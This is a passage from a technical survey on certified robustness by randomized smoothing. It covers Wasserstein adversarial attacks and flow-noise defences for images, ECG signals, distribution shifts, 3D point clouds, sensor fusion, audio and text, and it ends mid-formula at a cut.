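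W(x, x′) = min over Π of the sum of Π_ij · C_ij over all i and j,

where Π ranges over all plans that start from x and end at x′. The 1 in the name means that the cost grows in proportion to the distance, not to its square or some other power.

Shifting a whole picture by one pixel gives a Wasserstein distance of 1. Moving 10% of the mass by one pixel gives a distance of 0.1, as does moving 1% of it by ten pixels. Turning a picture with one white half and one black half into an even grey gives a far larger distance than a one-pixel shift, because half of the mass has to move to the other side.

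Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, considered an attacker who can submit any picture within a set Wasserstein distance of the original. Each step of their attack changes the picture in the direction that raises the network's error, then projects the result to a nearby picture within the allowed distance. Exact projection is slow because a transport plan for an MNIST digit has an entry for each of about 615,000 pairs of pixels. They therefore let mass move only within a 5 by 5 window and used a faster, approximate projection called projected Sinkhorn.

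At a radius of 0.1, the attack reduced an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 94.7% to 3%. On MNIST, it fooled an ordinary network on half of the digits at a radius of 0.5 and on 94% at a radius of 1. Wong and colleagues then trained a CIFAR-10 network on attacked pictures, which raised its accuracy under attack at radius 0.1 to 76%.

They could not turn this into a guarantee. The usual deterministic verifiers start from a lowest and a highest value for each pixel, but these ranges are useless here. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, so each holds about 0.03% of the mass on average. With a budget of 0.001, an attacker can empty such a pixel into its neighbour or fill it from the pixels around it. Every pixel's range then runs from black to white, and the verifier has to allow for all of them reaching their extremes at once.

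### Flows between neighbouring pixels

*Wasserstein Smoothing* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) gave the first certified defence against this attacker. It describes a change to a picture by the mass that each pixel passes to its immediate neighbours, rather than by a plan that links every pixel to every other. Each pair of horizontal or vertical neighbours gets one number, positive for mass that moves right or down and negative for mass that moves left or up. Together these numbers form a flow δ, which has (n − 1)m + n(m − 1) entries for an n by m picture, or 1,512 for an MNIST digit. Let Δ(x, δ) be the picture that results from applying δ to x.

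The idea is easiest to follow with a single row of pixels. Take

x = 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0 and x′ = 0.3, 0.4, 0.1, 0.2.

The first pixel has 0.2 too much and only one neighbour, so it must pass 0.2 to the right. The second pixel then has 0.5 and its target is 0.4, so it passes on 0.1. The third then has 0.3 and its target is 0.1, so it passes on 0.2. The only possible flow is therefore 0.2, 0.1, 0.2.

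Cumulative sums give the same numbers. Adding up x from the left gives 0.5, 0.8, 1, 1, and adding up x′ gives 0.3, 0.7, 0.8, 1. The differences are 0.2, 0.1, 0.2 and 0. Their absolute values add up to 0.5, which is both the ℓ1 norm of the flow and the Wasserstein distance between the two rows. Mass that travels three pixels crosses three boundaries, so it adds three times its amount to both the ℓ1 norm and the transport cost.

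In a two-dimensional picture, the flow is no longer unique. Mass can reach the same pixel by different routes, and it can even circle around four neighbouring pixels and leave the picture unchanged. Levine and Feizi prove that the smallest flow still gives the distance:

W(x, x′) = min ‖δ‖₁ over all flows δ with Δ(x, δ) = x′.

This lemma follows from a result that Ling and Okada proved in 2007. It holds when C_ij counts steps along rows and columns, so that a diagonal neighbour is 2 steps away.

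### Laplace noise on the flows

Applying one flow and then another has the same effect as applying their sum:

Δ(Δ(x, δ), δ′) = Δ(x, δ + δ′).

Flows are therefore an additive transformation. The smoothed classifier votes on copies of the picture changed by random flows. As with brightness shifts, an attack δ only moves the centre of the noise from zero to δ. Flows don't resample the picture, so they cause no interpolation error. They can push pixel values below zero, but the theorem still holds, and the base classifier is trained on such pictures.

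Since the size of the attack is now an ℓ1 norm, Levine and Feizi use Laplace noise. Noise with standard deviation σ on each flow has density proportional to e^(−√2|t|/σ) at t. Moving its centre by an amount a changes the density at any point by a factor of at most e^(√2|a|/σ). The factors for separate flows multiply, so their exponents add, and an attack with ‖δ‖₁ = ρ changes the joint density by a factor of at most e^(√2ρ/σ).

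The attack can therefore divide the top class's share of votes by at most this factor and multiply any other class's share by at most the same factor. This gives their theorem: the label is safe against every attack of size up to ρ if the top class's share is at least e^(2√2ρ/σ) times the runner-up's. In practice they estimate only the top share f and replace the runner-up's share by 1 − f, which leads to

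ρ = (σ/(2√2)) · ln(f/(1 − f)).

The √2 in this formula appears because σ is the standard deviation of the noise. A second √2 comes from the way distance is measured. Wong and colleagues' attack pays for the straight-line distance between pixels, so a diagonal step costs it 1.41 instead of 2. With the same budget, it can produce a flow up to √2 times as large. Dividing ρ by √2 corrects for this, and the certified radius against their attack is

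(σ/4) · ln(f/(1 − f)).

If σ = 0.01 and f = 0.99, the radius is 0.0025 × ln 99, or about 0.0115. In colour images, the attack moves mass only within each channel, so the classifier adds separate flow noise to each of the three channels, and the formula stays the same.

The distance from x to x′ equals the distance from x′ to x, so the certificate is also an individual guarantee, as it is for brightness shifts.

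### Why flow noise is easier on the classifier

A defender could also certify against moved mass by adding Laplace noise directly to the pixel values. Moving an amount a from one pixel to another lowers one value by a and raises the other by a, so the ℓ1 norm of the pixel change is at most 2W. With the same σ and the same vote, the certified radius is √2 times smaller than with flow noise.

The difference in practice is larger, because networks recognise pictures with flow noise more easily than pictures with pixel noise. Suppose the network uses the total brightness of a square patch, k pixels on each side, to tell whether a stroke passes through it. Pixel noise adds k² independent errors to this total, giving it a variance of k²σ². Flow noise inside the patch only moves mass between its pixels, which leaves the total unchanged. Only the 4k flows across the edge change the total, so its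 variance is 4kσ², which grows with the patch's perimeter rather than its area.

For a patch of 14 by 14 pixels, the variance is 196σ² with pixel noise and 56σ² with flow noise. For a single pixel, flow noise has the larger variance, 4σ² compared with σ². Flow noise has the smaller variance only for patches wider than four pixels, which suits digits because their strokes and loops extend over many pixels. At σ = 0.02 on MNIST, the base classifier labelled 79.7% of single noisy copies correctly with flow noise and 67.1% with pixel noise.

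### What Levine and Feizi certified

They used 10,000 votes per picture and allowed a failure probability of 5%, much laxer than Cohen and colleagues' 0.1%. The table shows the smoothed classifier's accuracy and the median certified radius, which is the largest radius at which at least half of the test pictures are certified with the correct label. They tested plain pixel noise only on MNIST.

| Dataset | σ | Flow noise, accuracy | Flow noise, median radius | Pixel noise, accuracy | Pixel noise, median radius |
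|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.005 | 98.7% | 0.0101 | 98.9% | 0.0062 |
| | 0.01 | 98.0% | 0.0132 | 97.4% | 0.0053 |
| | 0.02 | 94.0% | 0.0095 | 91.1% | 0.0030 |
| | 0.05 | 74.2% | 0 | 61.4% | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.00005 | 87.0% | 0.000101 | – | – |
| | 0.0001 | 83.4% | 0.000179 | – | – |
| | 0.0002 | 77.6% | 0.000223 | – | – |
| | 0.0005 | 68.8% | 0.000209 | – | – |

On MNIST, the best median radius was 0.0132 with flow noise and 0.0062 with pixel noise, a ratio of 2.1, whereas the formulas alone would give 1.4. At the lowest noise level on each dataset, the median radius for flow noise equals the largest that 10,000 unanimous votes can support. At least half of the pictures must therefore have received every vote for the right class, and only the number of votes limited their radius.

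These were the first certificates of their kind, and their radii are very small. A radius of 0.0132 covers an attacker who moves about 1.3% of the image's mass by one pixel. A typical MNIST digit has about as much mass as a hundred white pixels, so the attacker can move little more than one white pixel's mass to an adjacent pixel. The best CIFAR-10 radius, 0.000223, covers an attacker who moves two thirds of one average colour value, out of the image's 3,072, by one pixel.

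Levine and Feizi also ran Wong and colleagues' attack on the smoothed classifiers. They attacked a version that averages the base classifier's scores instead of its votes, and estimated the gradient from 128 noisy copies at each step. On both datasets, the smoothed classifier resisted the attack much better than an ordinary network. On MNIST, it was also more robust than the network trained on attacked images when the changes were small, but less robust when they were large. On CIFAR-10, the network trained on attacked images was more robust than the smoothed classifier.

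The classifier withstood the attack up to a median radius about a hundred times the median certified radius. Either the certificate was far too conservative or the attack was far too weak, and Levine and Feizi called for work on both.

### Stronger attacks

The attack turned out to be weak. Wu, Wang and Yu (2020), in *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks*, tested its approximate projection on two random arrays a distance of 0.797 apart. Projecting one array to within 0.5 of the other should leave them exactly 0.5 apart, but the approximate method left them between 0.27 and 0.44 apart, depending on its settings. The attack was therefore using much smaller perturbations than the limit allowed.

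They searched over transport plans, for which they could compute the projection almost exactly, instead of over pictures. The table compares the accuracy of ordinary networks under the two versions of the attack. The ImageNet figures are for 100 pictures.

| Dataset | Radius | Approximate projection | Exact projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 95.2% | 63.4% |
| | 0.5 | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.001 | 89.9% | 30.3% |
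| | 0.005 | 65.6% | 3.4% |
| ImageNet | 0.001 | 61.2% | 9.0% |
| | 0.005 | 38.1% | 7.0% |

On CIFAR-10, the exact attack fools an ordinary network on most images at a radius of 0.001, which is less than five times the best certified radius. Much of the hundredfold gap therefore probably came from the attack. The exact share is uncertain because these networks had no smoothing, and a smoothed classifier should withstand larger perturbations.

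Training on stronger attacks also makes networks more robust. Wu and colleagues trained an MNIST network on the stronger attack, and it kept 59.7% accuracy at a radius of 0.5 under all three attacks they compared. A network trained on the older attack kept 0.6%. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.005, the corresponding accuracies were 56.8% and 41.2%.

*Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses* (Hu, Salman and colleagues, 2020) strengthened the attack in another way. Wong and colleagues had used only the sign of the gradient at each pixel, which changes all pixels by the same amount. Hu and colleagues kept the gradient's relative sizes across pixels and took larger steps. They tested both attacks on the MNIST network that Wong and colleagues had trained to resist their own attack. At a radius of about 0.13, its accuracy fell from 94% under the old attack to 39% under the new one. At 0.26,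 it fell from 91% to 8%.

The attack's speed also matters, because training on attacked pictures means running the attack repeatedly. *A Framework for Verification of Wasserstein Adversarial Robustness* (2021) runs the attack on flows between neighbouring pixels, which Levine and Feizi introduced for defence. Keeping a flow within an ℓ1 limit is much easier than projecting a picture within a Wasserstein limit. With both attacks capped at 30 steps, this one took about a 160th of the time of Wong and colleagues' attack but needed changes about 1.2 times as large.

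### Two flaws in the original definition

Hu and colleagues also found that an attacker can darken a picture without increasing the Wasserstein distance under the original definition, which normalises both pictures before comparing them. They divided every pixel value of the MNIST test digits by 30, which leaves the distance at zero, and the network that Wong and colleagues had trained for robustness mislabelled 86% of the digits.

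They fixed this by requiring the attacked picture to have the same total brightness as the original. Another defence is to have the classifier first normalise every picture by dividing it by its total brightness. Levine and Feizi's theorem is about normalised pictures, so it covers dimming only if the classifier takes this step.

The other flaw concerns pixels that become brighter than white. Attack programs usually clip these to the allowed range, which is harmless when the limit applies to each pixel separately. Under a Wasserstein limit, clipping removes mass and can put the picture outside the allowed distance. Wong and colleagues' attack used so little of its budget that this rarely mattered. With Hu and colleagues' stronger steps, clipped pictures exceeded the budget by 50% on average and sometimes by more than 200%. Hu and colleagues and Wu and colleagues therefore built the pixel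 range into their projections. Without this correction, an attack may seem stronger only because it exceeds the allowed distance. On MNIST at a radius of 0.1, Wu and colleagues' attack left accuracy at 42.6% before they enforced the pixel range and 63.4% after.

### What a rotation costs

The case for the Wasserstein distance was that it treats ordinary changes, such as shifts and rotations, as small. Hu and colleagues measured what these changes cost on average:

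| Change | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Shift by 5% of the width | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Shift by 10% of the width | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Rotation by 5° | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Rotation by 20° | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| Blur, 3 pixels wide | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Blur, 7 pixels wide | 1.6 | 2.2 |

They point out that Wasserstein distance grows roughly in proportion to the size of the change, unlike ℓ2 distance. By this measure, Levine and Feizi's median radius on MNIST covers a rotation of less than a fifth of a degree, and their CIFAR-10 radius about a thousandth of a degree. Li and colleagues instead sampled angles and certified 97.4% of MNIST digits for every rotation up to 50°.

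Training against Wasserstein attacks did little to help with ordinary image changes either. Hu and colleagues' robust MNIST network classified 79.1% of digits correctly after a 20° rotation, compared with 91.9% for an ordinary network. On CIFAR-10, the robust network's accuracy was about ten points lower on clean and shifted images but six points higher after a 20° rotation. The only large gain was on blurred CIFAR-10 images, where accuracy at a blur width of 3 pixels rose from 35.1% to 69.5%.

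Hu and colleagues offer two explanations. The defences may not yet reach a large enough radius, in which case better training would help, or the Wasserstein ball may contain too many changes unrelated to rotation or blur. In a rotation, neighbouring pixels move in nearly the same direction by nearly the same amount, while an attacker limited only by Wasserstein distance can scatter mass in any direction. Hu and colleagues suggest limiting the attacker to smooth movements, but the constraint they consider most direct is not convex, so existing projection methods cannot handle it. Ruoss and colleagues' deterministic certificate for smooth warps includes such a limit.

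The second explanation seems more serious, because a much larger Wasserstein radius might not be desirable. Shifting a digit by one pixel changes it by a Wasserstein distance of 1, but so does moving a tenth of its ink by ten pixels, which could be enough to close the top of a 4 and make it a 9. A classifier certified at radius 1 would have to give both digits the same label, so it would be wrong about one of them.

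### A tighter certificate

Levine and Feizi's radius is smaller than it needs to be, because the proof assumes that an attack can both increase the other classes' share and decrease the top class's share by the largest possible factor. The shares add up to one, so bounding the other classes' share is enough. If the top class starts with a share of f, the other classes' combined share can grow from 1 − f to at most e^(√2ρ/σ)(1 − f), and the prediction stays the same as long as this bound is less than half.

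*Black-Box Certification with Randomized Smoothing* contains this bound for Laplace noise. *Black-Box Certification with Randomized Smoothing* (2020) states it for pixel changes, but the proof for flows uses nothing about the attack except its ℓ1 norm, so the bound carries over. The certified radius against straight-line transport costs becomes

(σ/2) · ln(1/(2(1 − f))).

The formula has the same shape as the one for exponential blur noise, and it never gives a smaller radius than Levine and Feizi's.

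Uniform noise can also be used, since the ℓ1 certificate that DeformRS uses for displacements applies to flows too. *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for L_1 Certified Robustness* (2021) proves the certificate. The table compares the radii for flows when every kind of noise has a standard deviation of 0.01.

| Share of votes f | Levine and Feizi's formula | Tighter formula, same noise | Uniform noise |
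|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.0055 | 0.0080 | 0.0098 |
| 0.99 | 0.0115 | 0.0196 | 0.0120 |
| 0.999 | 0.0173 | 0.0311 | 0.0122 |

Uniform noise is best for close votes and Laplace noise for lopsided ones, provided the base classifier performs equally well under both. The tighter Laplace formula uses the same votes, so it can be applied to Levine and Feizi's published results. Their best median radius rises from 0.0132 to about 0.023 on MNIST and from 0.000223 to about 0.00038 on CIFAR-10. These gains are worthwhile, but the median MNIST certificate still covers moving only about 2.3% of a digit's mass by one pixel.

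### Heart traces

The method fits one-dimensional data better than images. The flow between two rows of numbers is unique, cumulative sums give the distance directly, and there are no diagonals to cause the loss of a second factor of √2. In *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data*, Wang, Xiong and Lou (2023) tried it on electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity over time. Moving mass here means moving part of the signal slightly earlier or later.

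Their attack limits first how much each value can change, then the Wasserstein distance. It changed the label of up to 100% of the traces in one dataset, 74% in another and 62% in a third. Smoothing the flows gave limited protection. With σ = 0.01, Wang and colleagues could certify every trace only for radii below about 0.01. In a separate test with σ = 0.1, the smoothed classifier recovered some of the traces the attack had flipped, but few once the distance exceeded 0.06. Two altered traces at about that distance still looked almost identical to the originals.

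The certified accuracies at larger radii are doubtful. They stopped falling beyond a radius of 0.1, although a certificate should become harder to obtain as the radius grows. Wang and colleagues averaged the classifier's scores over 100 noisy copies and appear to have used that average in the formula instead of a lower confidence bound. If the average is 1, the formula gives an infinite radius. With a 95% lower bound, 100 unanimous votes at σ = 0.01 support a radius of only about 0.012.

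### Shifts of a whole data distribution

Researchers also use the Wasserstein distance to compare two collections of pictures instead of two single pictures. The mass then consists of whole pictures, and the distance each one moves is the size of the change to it. If the Wasserstein distance between last year's photographs and this year's is ε, changing the pictures by ε on average could turn one collection into the other.

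Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, use smoothing to limit how far accuracy can fall under such a shift. Their classifier applies one random transformation to each picture and labels the result, with no vote. Let ψ(d) be an upper limit on how much the chance of a correct label can change when a picture changes by d. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ,

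ψ(d) = 2Φ(d/(2σ)) − 1.

If the collections are at most ε apart, the theorem guarantees that accuracy on the new one is at most ψ(ε) lower than on the old one.

The proof pairs each original image with a perturbed one so that the average distance between them, ε, is as small as possible. If two paired images are a distance d apart, their chances of being labeled correctly differ by at most ψ(d). Because ψ rises more and more slowly as d grows, the average of ψ(d) over all pairs, and therefore the drop in accuracy, is at most ψ(ε). If ε is half of σ, accuracy can drop by at most 20 percentage points.

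The attacker in this setting has one budget for the whole collection and can divide it among the pictures. It doesn't need to change a picture that the classifier already gets wrong, and it can skip one that would need a large change, leaving more of the budget for easier targets. *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (2023) describes an attack of this kind, which rescales all the changes together after each step to keep their combined size over the test set within the limit.

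Kumar and colleagues applied their theorem to additive changes in colour, hue, brightness and saturation on CIFAR-10. A certificate for the whole distribution took 100,000 noisy samples and about 25 seconds. Cohen and colleagues need about as many samples to certify a single picture. For changes that scale the red, green and blue channels separately, Kumar and colleagues certified 87.1% accuracy regardless of the size of the shift, ε. The guarantee holds for any ε because the classifier in that test uses one colour channel chosen at random, with its brightest value set back to 1, which cancels the scaling.

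The theorem also applies when the training pictures are altered instead of the test pictures. Some tools make small changes to published pictures so that networks trained on them fail on clean ones, which can keep personal photographs from being used as training data. If the changes are small on average, a smoothed classifier's accuracy on the clean pictures must stay close to its accuracy on the altered ones, so these tools cannot fully succeed against it. In the paper's test, the smoothed classifier resisted the tool, but its overall accuracy was much lower.

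Kumar and colleagues' certificate is a distributional guarantee. Using it requires knowing how far the new pictures are from the old ones, which cannot be found from the theorem. If the distance allows only colour changes, a single new picture that is not a recoloured version of an old one makes the distance infinite. Photographs taken next year will show different scenes, so the certificate applies only if they are compared with imagined photographs of the same scenes under last year's conditions. Kumar and colleagues note that fixed distances like theirs may not suit more complicated shifts, such as changes in the weather.

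## Does the method carry over to 3D point clouds, sound and text?

A point cloud is a list of points in space, each with three coordinates. Laser scanners produce point clouds, and programs can sample them from the surface of a computer model. A cloud has no pixel grid, so rotating it only means applying a formula to each point's coordinates. Turning a cloud twice by 15° about a vertical axis therefore gives the same result as turning it once by 30°. There is no interpolation error, so the classifier no longer needs the second layer of noise, the vignette or the blur.

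Rotations are harder to handle in 3D because the order of rotations about different axes matters. If we turn a point on the z-axis by 90° about the x-axis and then by 90° about the y-axis, it ends up on the y-axis. In the opposite order, it ends up on the x-axis. The angles add up to the same totals in both cases, so the totals don't determine where the point ends up.

### Which 3D transformations add up

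*TPC* (Chu, Li and Li, 2022) sorts common point cloud transformations by how they combine. A shear moves each point sideways in proportion to its height, and a twist rotates each point about the vertical axis by an angle proportional to its height. Neither changes the heights, so applying either one twice is the same as applying it once with the two parameters added. Rotation about the vertical axis is additive too. For all three, smoothing takes a vote over the classifier's predictions on copies transformed with Gaussian noise on the parameter, and the usual formula gives the certified radius.

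A taper multiplies a point's horizontal coordinates by 1 + θz, where z is the point's height. Tapering twice with θ = 0.1 multiplies them by 1.21 at height 1, the same as a single taper with θ = 0.21. At height 0.5 it multiplies them by 1.1025, the same as a single taper with θ = 0.205. No single taper matches both, so tapers are not even resolvable.

Rotations about arbitrary axes are resolvable, since any two in a row equal a single rotation, but the rule for combining them is complicated. For example, a turn of 10° about the x-axis followed by 10° about the y-axis equals a turn of 14.1° about an axis close to the diagonal between them. Chu and colleagues found the resulting noise distribution too hard to work with.

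For tapers and general rotations, they use Li and colleagues' method instead, with Gaussian noise on the coordinates and sampled versions of the cloud. Bounding the gaps between samples took a Lipschitz constant and about 111,000 rotations of each picture for images, but a short formula is enough for point clouds. For a cloud of N points inside a sphere of radius 1, changing the taper by t moves the whole cloud by at most t√N/2. With 64 points and 101 evenly spaced tapers between −0.5 and 0.5, every tapered cloud in that range is within 0.02 of a sampled one.

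The attacker's rotation differs from the nearest sampled one by a rotation through some small angle θ′. This moves each point by at most θ′ times its distance from the centre, so the two rotated point clouds are at most θ′‖x‖₂ apart. The samples have to cover three parameters, two for the direction of the axis and one for the angle, so halving this bound takes eight times as many samples.

Exact rotation also removes a weakness of the image certificate. Suppose a defender certifies a received cloud against every rotation of up to 10°. If the attacker rotated the original by no more than 10°, one of these rotations recovers it exactly. The certificate is then an individual guarantee, which it wasn't for images because rotating an image back gives only a blurred copy.

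### Certified accuracy, and a deterministic comparison

The experiments use ModelNet40, a set of 12,311 computer models of objects in 40 classes. The usual network is PointNet, which processes each point separately and then takes the largest value of each feature over all points. The standard preparation centres each cloud and scales it to fit the unit sphere, which cancels shifts and changes of size.

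*Robustness Certification for Point Cloud Models* (Lorenz, Ruoss and colleagues, 2021) had already certified PointNet without smoothing. Its verifier, 3DCertify, bounds every coordinate above and below by linear functions of the transformation parameter, then passes these bounds through the network. The table compares certified accuracy for clouds of 64 points, with a dash where there is no figure.

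| Transformation | Range | Chu and colleagues | Lorenz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation about the vertical axis | ±20° | 84.2% | 81.8% |
| | ±60° | 83.8% | 81.0% |
| | ±180° | 81.3% | – |
| Rotation about any axis | up to 10° | 69.2% | – |
| | up to 15° | 55.5% | – |
| Rotations about three axes in turn | ±5° each | 69.2% | 49.6% |
| Shear | up to 0.03 | 83.4% | 59.8% |
| | up to 0.2 | 77.7% | – |
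| Twist | ±20° | 83.8% | 20.3% |
| | ±180° | 64.3% | – |
| Taper | ±0.1 | 78.1% | 69.0% |
| | ±0.2 | 76.5% | 23.9% |
| Twist, taper and vertical rotation | ±20°, ±0.2, ±1° | 63.1% | 4.6% |

The 69.2% figure appears twice because Chu and colleagues certify three successive turns of up to 5° by certifying every rotation of up to 10°. The three turns can add up to at most about 8.8°, so the 10° requirement is slightly stricter than necessary.

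The gaps for twisting and tapering probably exaggerate the advantage of smoothing. A verifier does much better when it splits the parameter range into short pieces and checks each one. Without splitting, Lorenz and colleagues certified turns of up to 1.5° about each of three axes for only 8.7% of the clouds that the network classified correctly. With splitting, they reached about 70% at 2°. Their twist and taper figures seem to come from the version without splitting, although a twist has a single parameter, so splitting its range would take little computation. Chu and colleagues also trained their networks on the transformation being certified, while the verifier's network was trained only on rotations about the vertical axis.

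Larger clouds are a more basic problem for the verifier, because its bounds on PointNet's max-pooling step get looser as the number of points grows. For rotations of up to 3° without splitting, the share of correctly classified clouds it certified fell from 97.5% with 16 points to 37.1% with 1,024. Smoothing doesn't need these bounds because it only counts the classifier's votes, and larger clouds are easier to recognise. Chu and colleagues used smoothing to certify 90.5% of all clouds at 1,024 points.

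### 3DeformRS and its attacker

Pérez and colleagues adapt DeformRS to point clouds, again adding the noise ε to the attacker's parameter φ and deforming the original once with the sum. They use uniform noise for rotations and Gaussian noise for everything else, and take 1,000 votes per cloud. The method handles every deformation the same way, including rotation about three axes, tapering and affine maps with twelve parameters.

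Chu and colleagues state that certifying the parameter is equivalent to certifying the input, because a point cloud needs no interpolation. This holds for shifts, shears, twists and rotations about one axis. If an attacker uploads a cloud twisted by φ and the classifier twists it again by ε, the result is exactly the original twisted by φ + ε. For these transformations, the attacker is the same as in their work.

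For the others, the two attackers differ. Suppose the attacker turns a cloud by 30° about the z-axis and uploads it, and the classifier then turns it by 20° about the x-axis. The theorem instead adds the angles before a single deformation, which always turns about the x-axis first. That gives a different cloud, so the certificate doesn't cover the uploaded one, as with DeformRS on images.

For linear maps, the certified radius shrinks if the certificate has to cover an upload that the attacker has already transformed. If the attacker applies the matrix I + A and the classifier then applies I + B, the result is I + A + B + BA. Pérez and colleagues add A and B, leaving out BA. Chu and colleagues account for BA because it changes the shape of the noise, much as a contrast change rescales brightness noise. Accounting for it reduces a radius of 0.2 to at most 0.17. Chu and colleagues certified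 74.0% of clouds for every A with a norm of up to 0.1.

The next table gives the average certified radius that Pérez and colleagues report for four networks on ModelNet40. For rotation about three axes, the radius limits the sum of the three angles. Twist is measured per unit of height.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Vertical axis | Three axes | Twist | Shear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 85.9% | 151° | 12° | 142° | 0.42 |
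| PointNet++ | 90.0% | 83° | 14° | 95° | 0.55 |
| DGCNN | 90.0% | 74° | 15° | 102° | 0.54 |
| CurveNet | 93.8% | 44° | 19° | 87° | 0.56 |

PointNet was the least accurate network but by far the most robust to rotation about the vertical axis, because it was the only one trained on such rotations. This training also helped against twisting, which turns points about the same axis, but not against rotation about three axes, where PointNet came last. On ScanObjectNN, a set of 2,902 scans of real objects, PointNet was trained without these rotations, and its radius for the vertical axis was only 17°. In a separate test, training PointNet++ and DGCNN on rotated, shifted or twisted clouds changed their clean accuracy by less than 1.5 percentage points and usually made them more robust.

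Pérez and colleagues also compared their method with 3DCertify. On clouds of 1,024 points rotated by up to 3°, their method certified all of the correctly classified clouds, while 3DCertify certified 37.1%. They tried up to 18 noise levels for each cloud and kept the largest radius. Each noise level defines a different smoothed classifier, so a single classifier might not achieve this result. For 64 points, one noise level took about 40 seconds on an ordinary processor, while 3DCertify took about 13,000 seconds for a range of 1° and 89,000 for 10°.

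### Networks that ignore rotation by design

Some point cloud networks are built to give the same answer however the cloud is rotated, so there is nothing to certify about rotation. *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates* uses this property to certify that the label stays the same when an attacker moves the points in any way.

Plain Gaussian smoothing certifies every cloud within some distance r of the original. Rotation doesn't change the distribution of Gaussian noise, so a rotation-invariant network stays invariant after smoothing. Any cloud we can rotate to within r of the original therefore also gets the same label, and the certified region grows from one ball to all rotated copies of that ball. If the network is also invariant to shifts, the region includes all shifted copies, which makes it infinitely large.

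For shifts, the new condition is

‖Δ − Δ̄‖₂ < r,

where Δ lists how far each point moves and Δ̄ is the average movement. Suppose an attacker moves 32 of 64 points up by 0.2. The change has a norm of 1.13. Subtracting the average movement of 0.1 leaves every point displaced by 0.1 up or down, with a norm of 0.8. If all 64 points move together, nothing is left. For rotations, the defender finds the rotation that brings the attacked cloud closest to the original and measures the distance that remains.

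In the rotation test, Schuchardt and Günnemann moved the points by a total of 0.1 before rotating the cloud and used noise of σ = 0.1. The plain certificate covered almost no clouds once the rotation reached 2°. On MNIST, a 2° rotation alone moves an average cloud by 0.37, while 10,000 unanimous votes certify a radius of only 0.32. The invariance-aware certificate covered nearly the same share of clouds at all angles up to 10°, the largest they tried.

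They also looked for the best possible certificate based on the vote and the invariance. For shifts, the simple condition above is already the best. For rotations, a stronger certificate exists, and it helps a lot on very small clouds. With σ = 0.5, 80% of the votes and a cloud of norm 0.01, it raises the radius for a change of scale from 0.4 to 0.73. Real clouds are far larger than the noise, with average norms of 10.7 on MNIST and 19.2 on ModelNet40. In the rotation test, the stronger certificate covered no cloud that the simple one missed.

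The guarantees above all assume a limit on the total distance that the points move. *PointCert* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2023) instead covers an attacker who can add, delete or modify a limited number of points, and its guarantee has no sampling error. Neither kind of certificate replaces a rotation certificate if the network's output changes when the input is rotated.

### Cameras and laser scanners together

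Rotating a recorded point cloud is exact, but it doesn't reproduce what a scanner would record if the real object turned. A scanner records only the near side of a car, so when the car turns, some points vanish and others appear. *COMMIT* therefore certifies changes to the angle or distance of the car ahead in a simulated scene. A driving simulator produces the camera picture and laser scan for each value of this parameter. Successive changes don't need to combine into a single change, because the method adds noise only to the sensor readings and samples the parameter.

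Each sensor gets its own amount of noise. If the gap to the nearest sample is M_x for the picture and M_p for the scan, the proof depends on

√((M_x/σ_x)² + (M_p/σ_p)²).

An object detector returns a box and a confidence score rather than a class, so the smoothed detector takes the median of the outputs instead of a majority vote. The bound then comes from a lower percentile of the outputs at the sampled angles. For instance, if each gap is half a standard deviation, the median score after the attack is at least the lowest of the 24th percentiles at those angles.

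The gap is the weak point because a simulator has no formula to differentiate. *COMMIT* instead assumes that within a short enough interval the sensor readings differ most at the ends. It supports this assumption with experiments but does not prove it, so the result is less secure than Li and colleagues' certificate for images.

They tested four detectors on 62 simulated scenes for each transformation. The table shows how often the detector provably finds the car with a confidence of at least 0.8, and how often the volume shared by its box and the true box is provably at least half their combined volume.

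| Detector | Sensors | Found, turned ±30° | Box, turned ±30° | Found, 10 to 15 m away | Box, 10 to 15 m away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | camera | 75.8% | 0% | 27.4% | 0% |
| SECOND | laser | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CLOCs | both | 50.0% | 53.2% | 61.3% | 48.4% |
| FocalsConv | both | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

All four detectors were perfect on unaltered scenes. Combining sensors helped CLOCs, the only detector with any certified boxes over these ranges. It did not protect detectors in general, since FocalsConv, which also combines them, always found a rotated car but had no certificate when the distance varied.

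### Sound

Fischer and colleagues also applied their method to the volume of audio recordings. Changing the volume by β decibels multiplies the signal by 10^(β/20), so a rise of 3 decibels followed by one of 2 is a rise of 5. Because volume changes add in this way, the classifier can vote on copies of the recording at random volumes.

Rounding breaks additivity slightly, as it does for gamma correction, but sound files usually store 65,536 levels instead of 256, so the error is smaller and a second layer of noise can cover it. Clipping a passage that has become too loud also breaks additivity, as it does for brightness. Delaying a recording by a whole number of samples is like shifting an image by whole pixels, while speeding it up requires resampling, as rotating an image does.

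### Text

An attacker changes a text by replacing, reordering, inserting or deleting words, rather than by varying an angle or volume. *Text-CRS* (2023) provides a smoothing method for each of these four operations, and one of the methods works for all four. The paper improved on earlier certificates for word replacement and set the first benchmarks for the other three operations.

For reordering, the parameter is a permutation of the words. Applying two permutations in a row gives another permutation, but their order matters, as it does for rotations in space. If the classifier votes on completely shuffled copies, the attacker's reordering has no effect, because shuffling a reordered text is the same as shuffling the original. However, the classifier then can't use word order. For replacement, the network represents each word as a list of numbers, so replacing a word adds a difference to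 that list, and the differences from successive replacements add up.

Deletion resembles blur, since deleting more words never restores a lost one. Suppose the classifier deletes each word with probability p and votes on what remains. If the attacker deletes j words, the classifier would have deleted all of them anyway in a share p^j of the original's copies, and those copies vote exactly as the attacked text does. As in the proof for exponential blur noise, the label is safe if

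1 − p_A < p^j/2,

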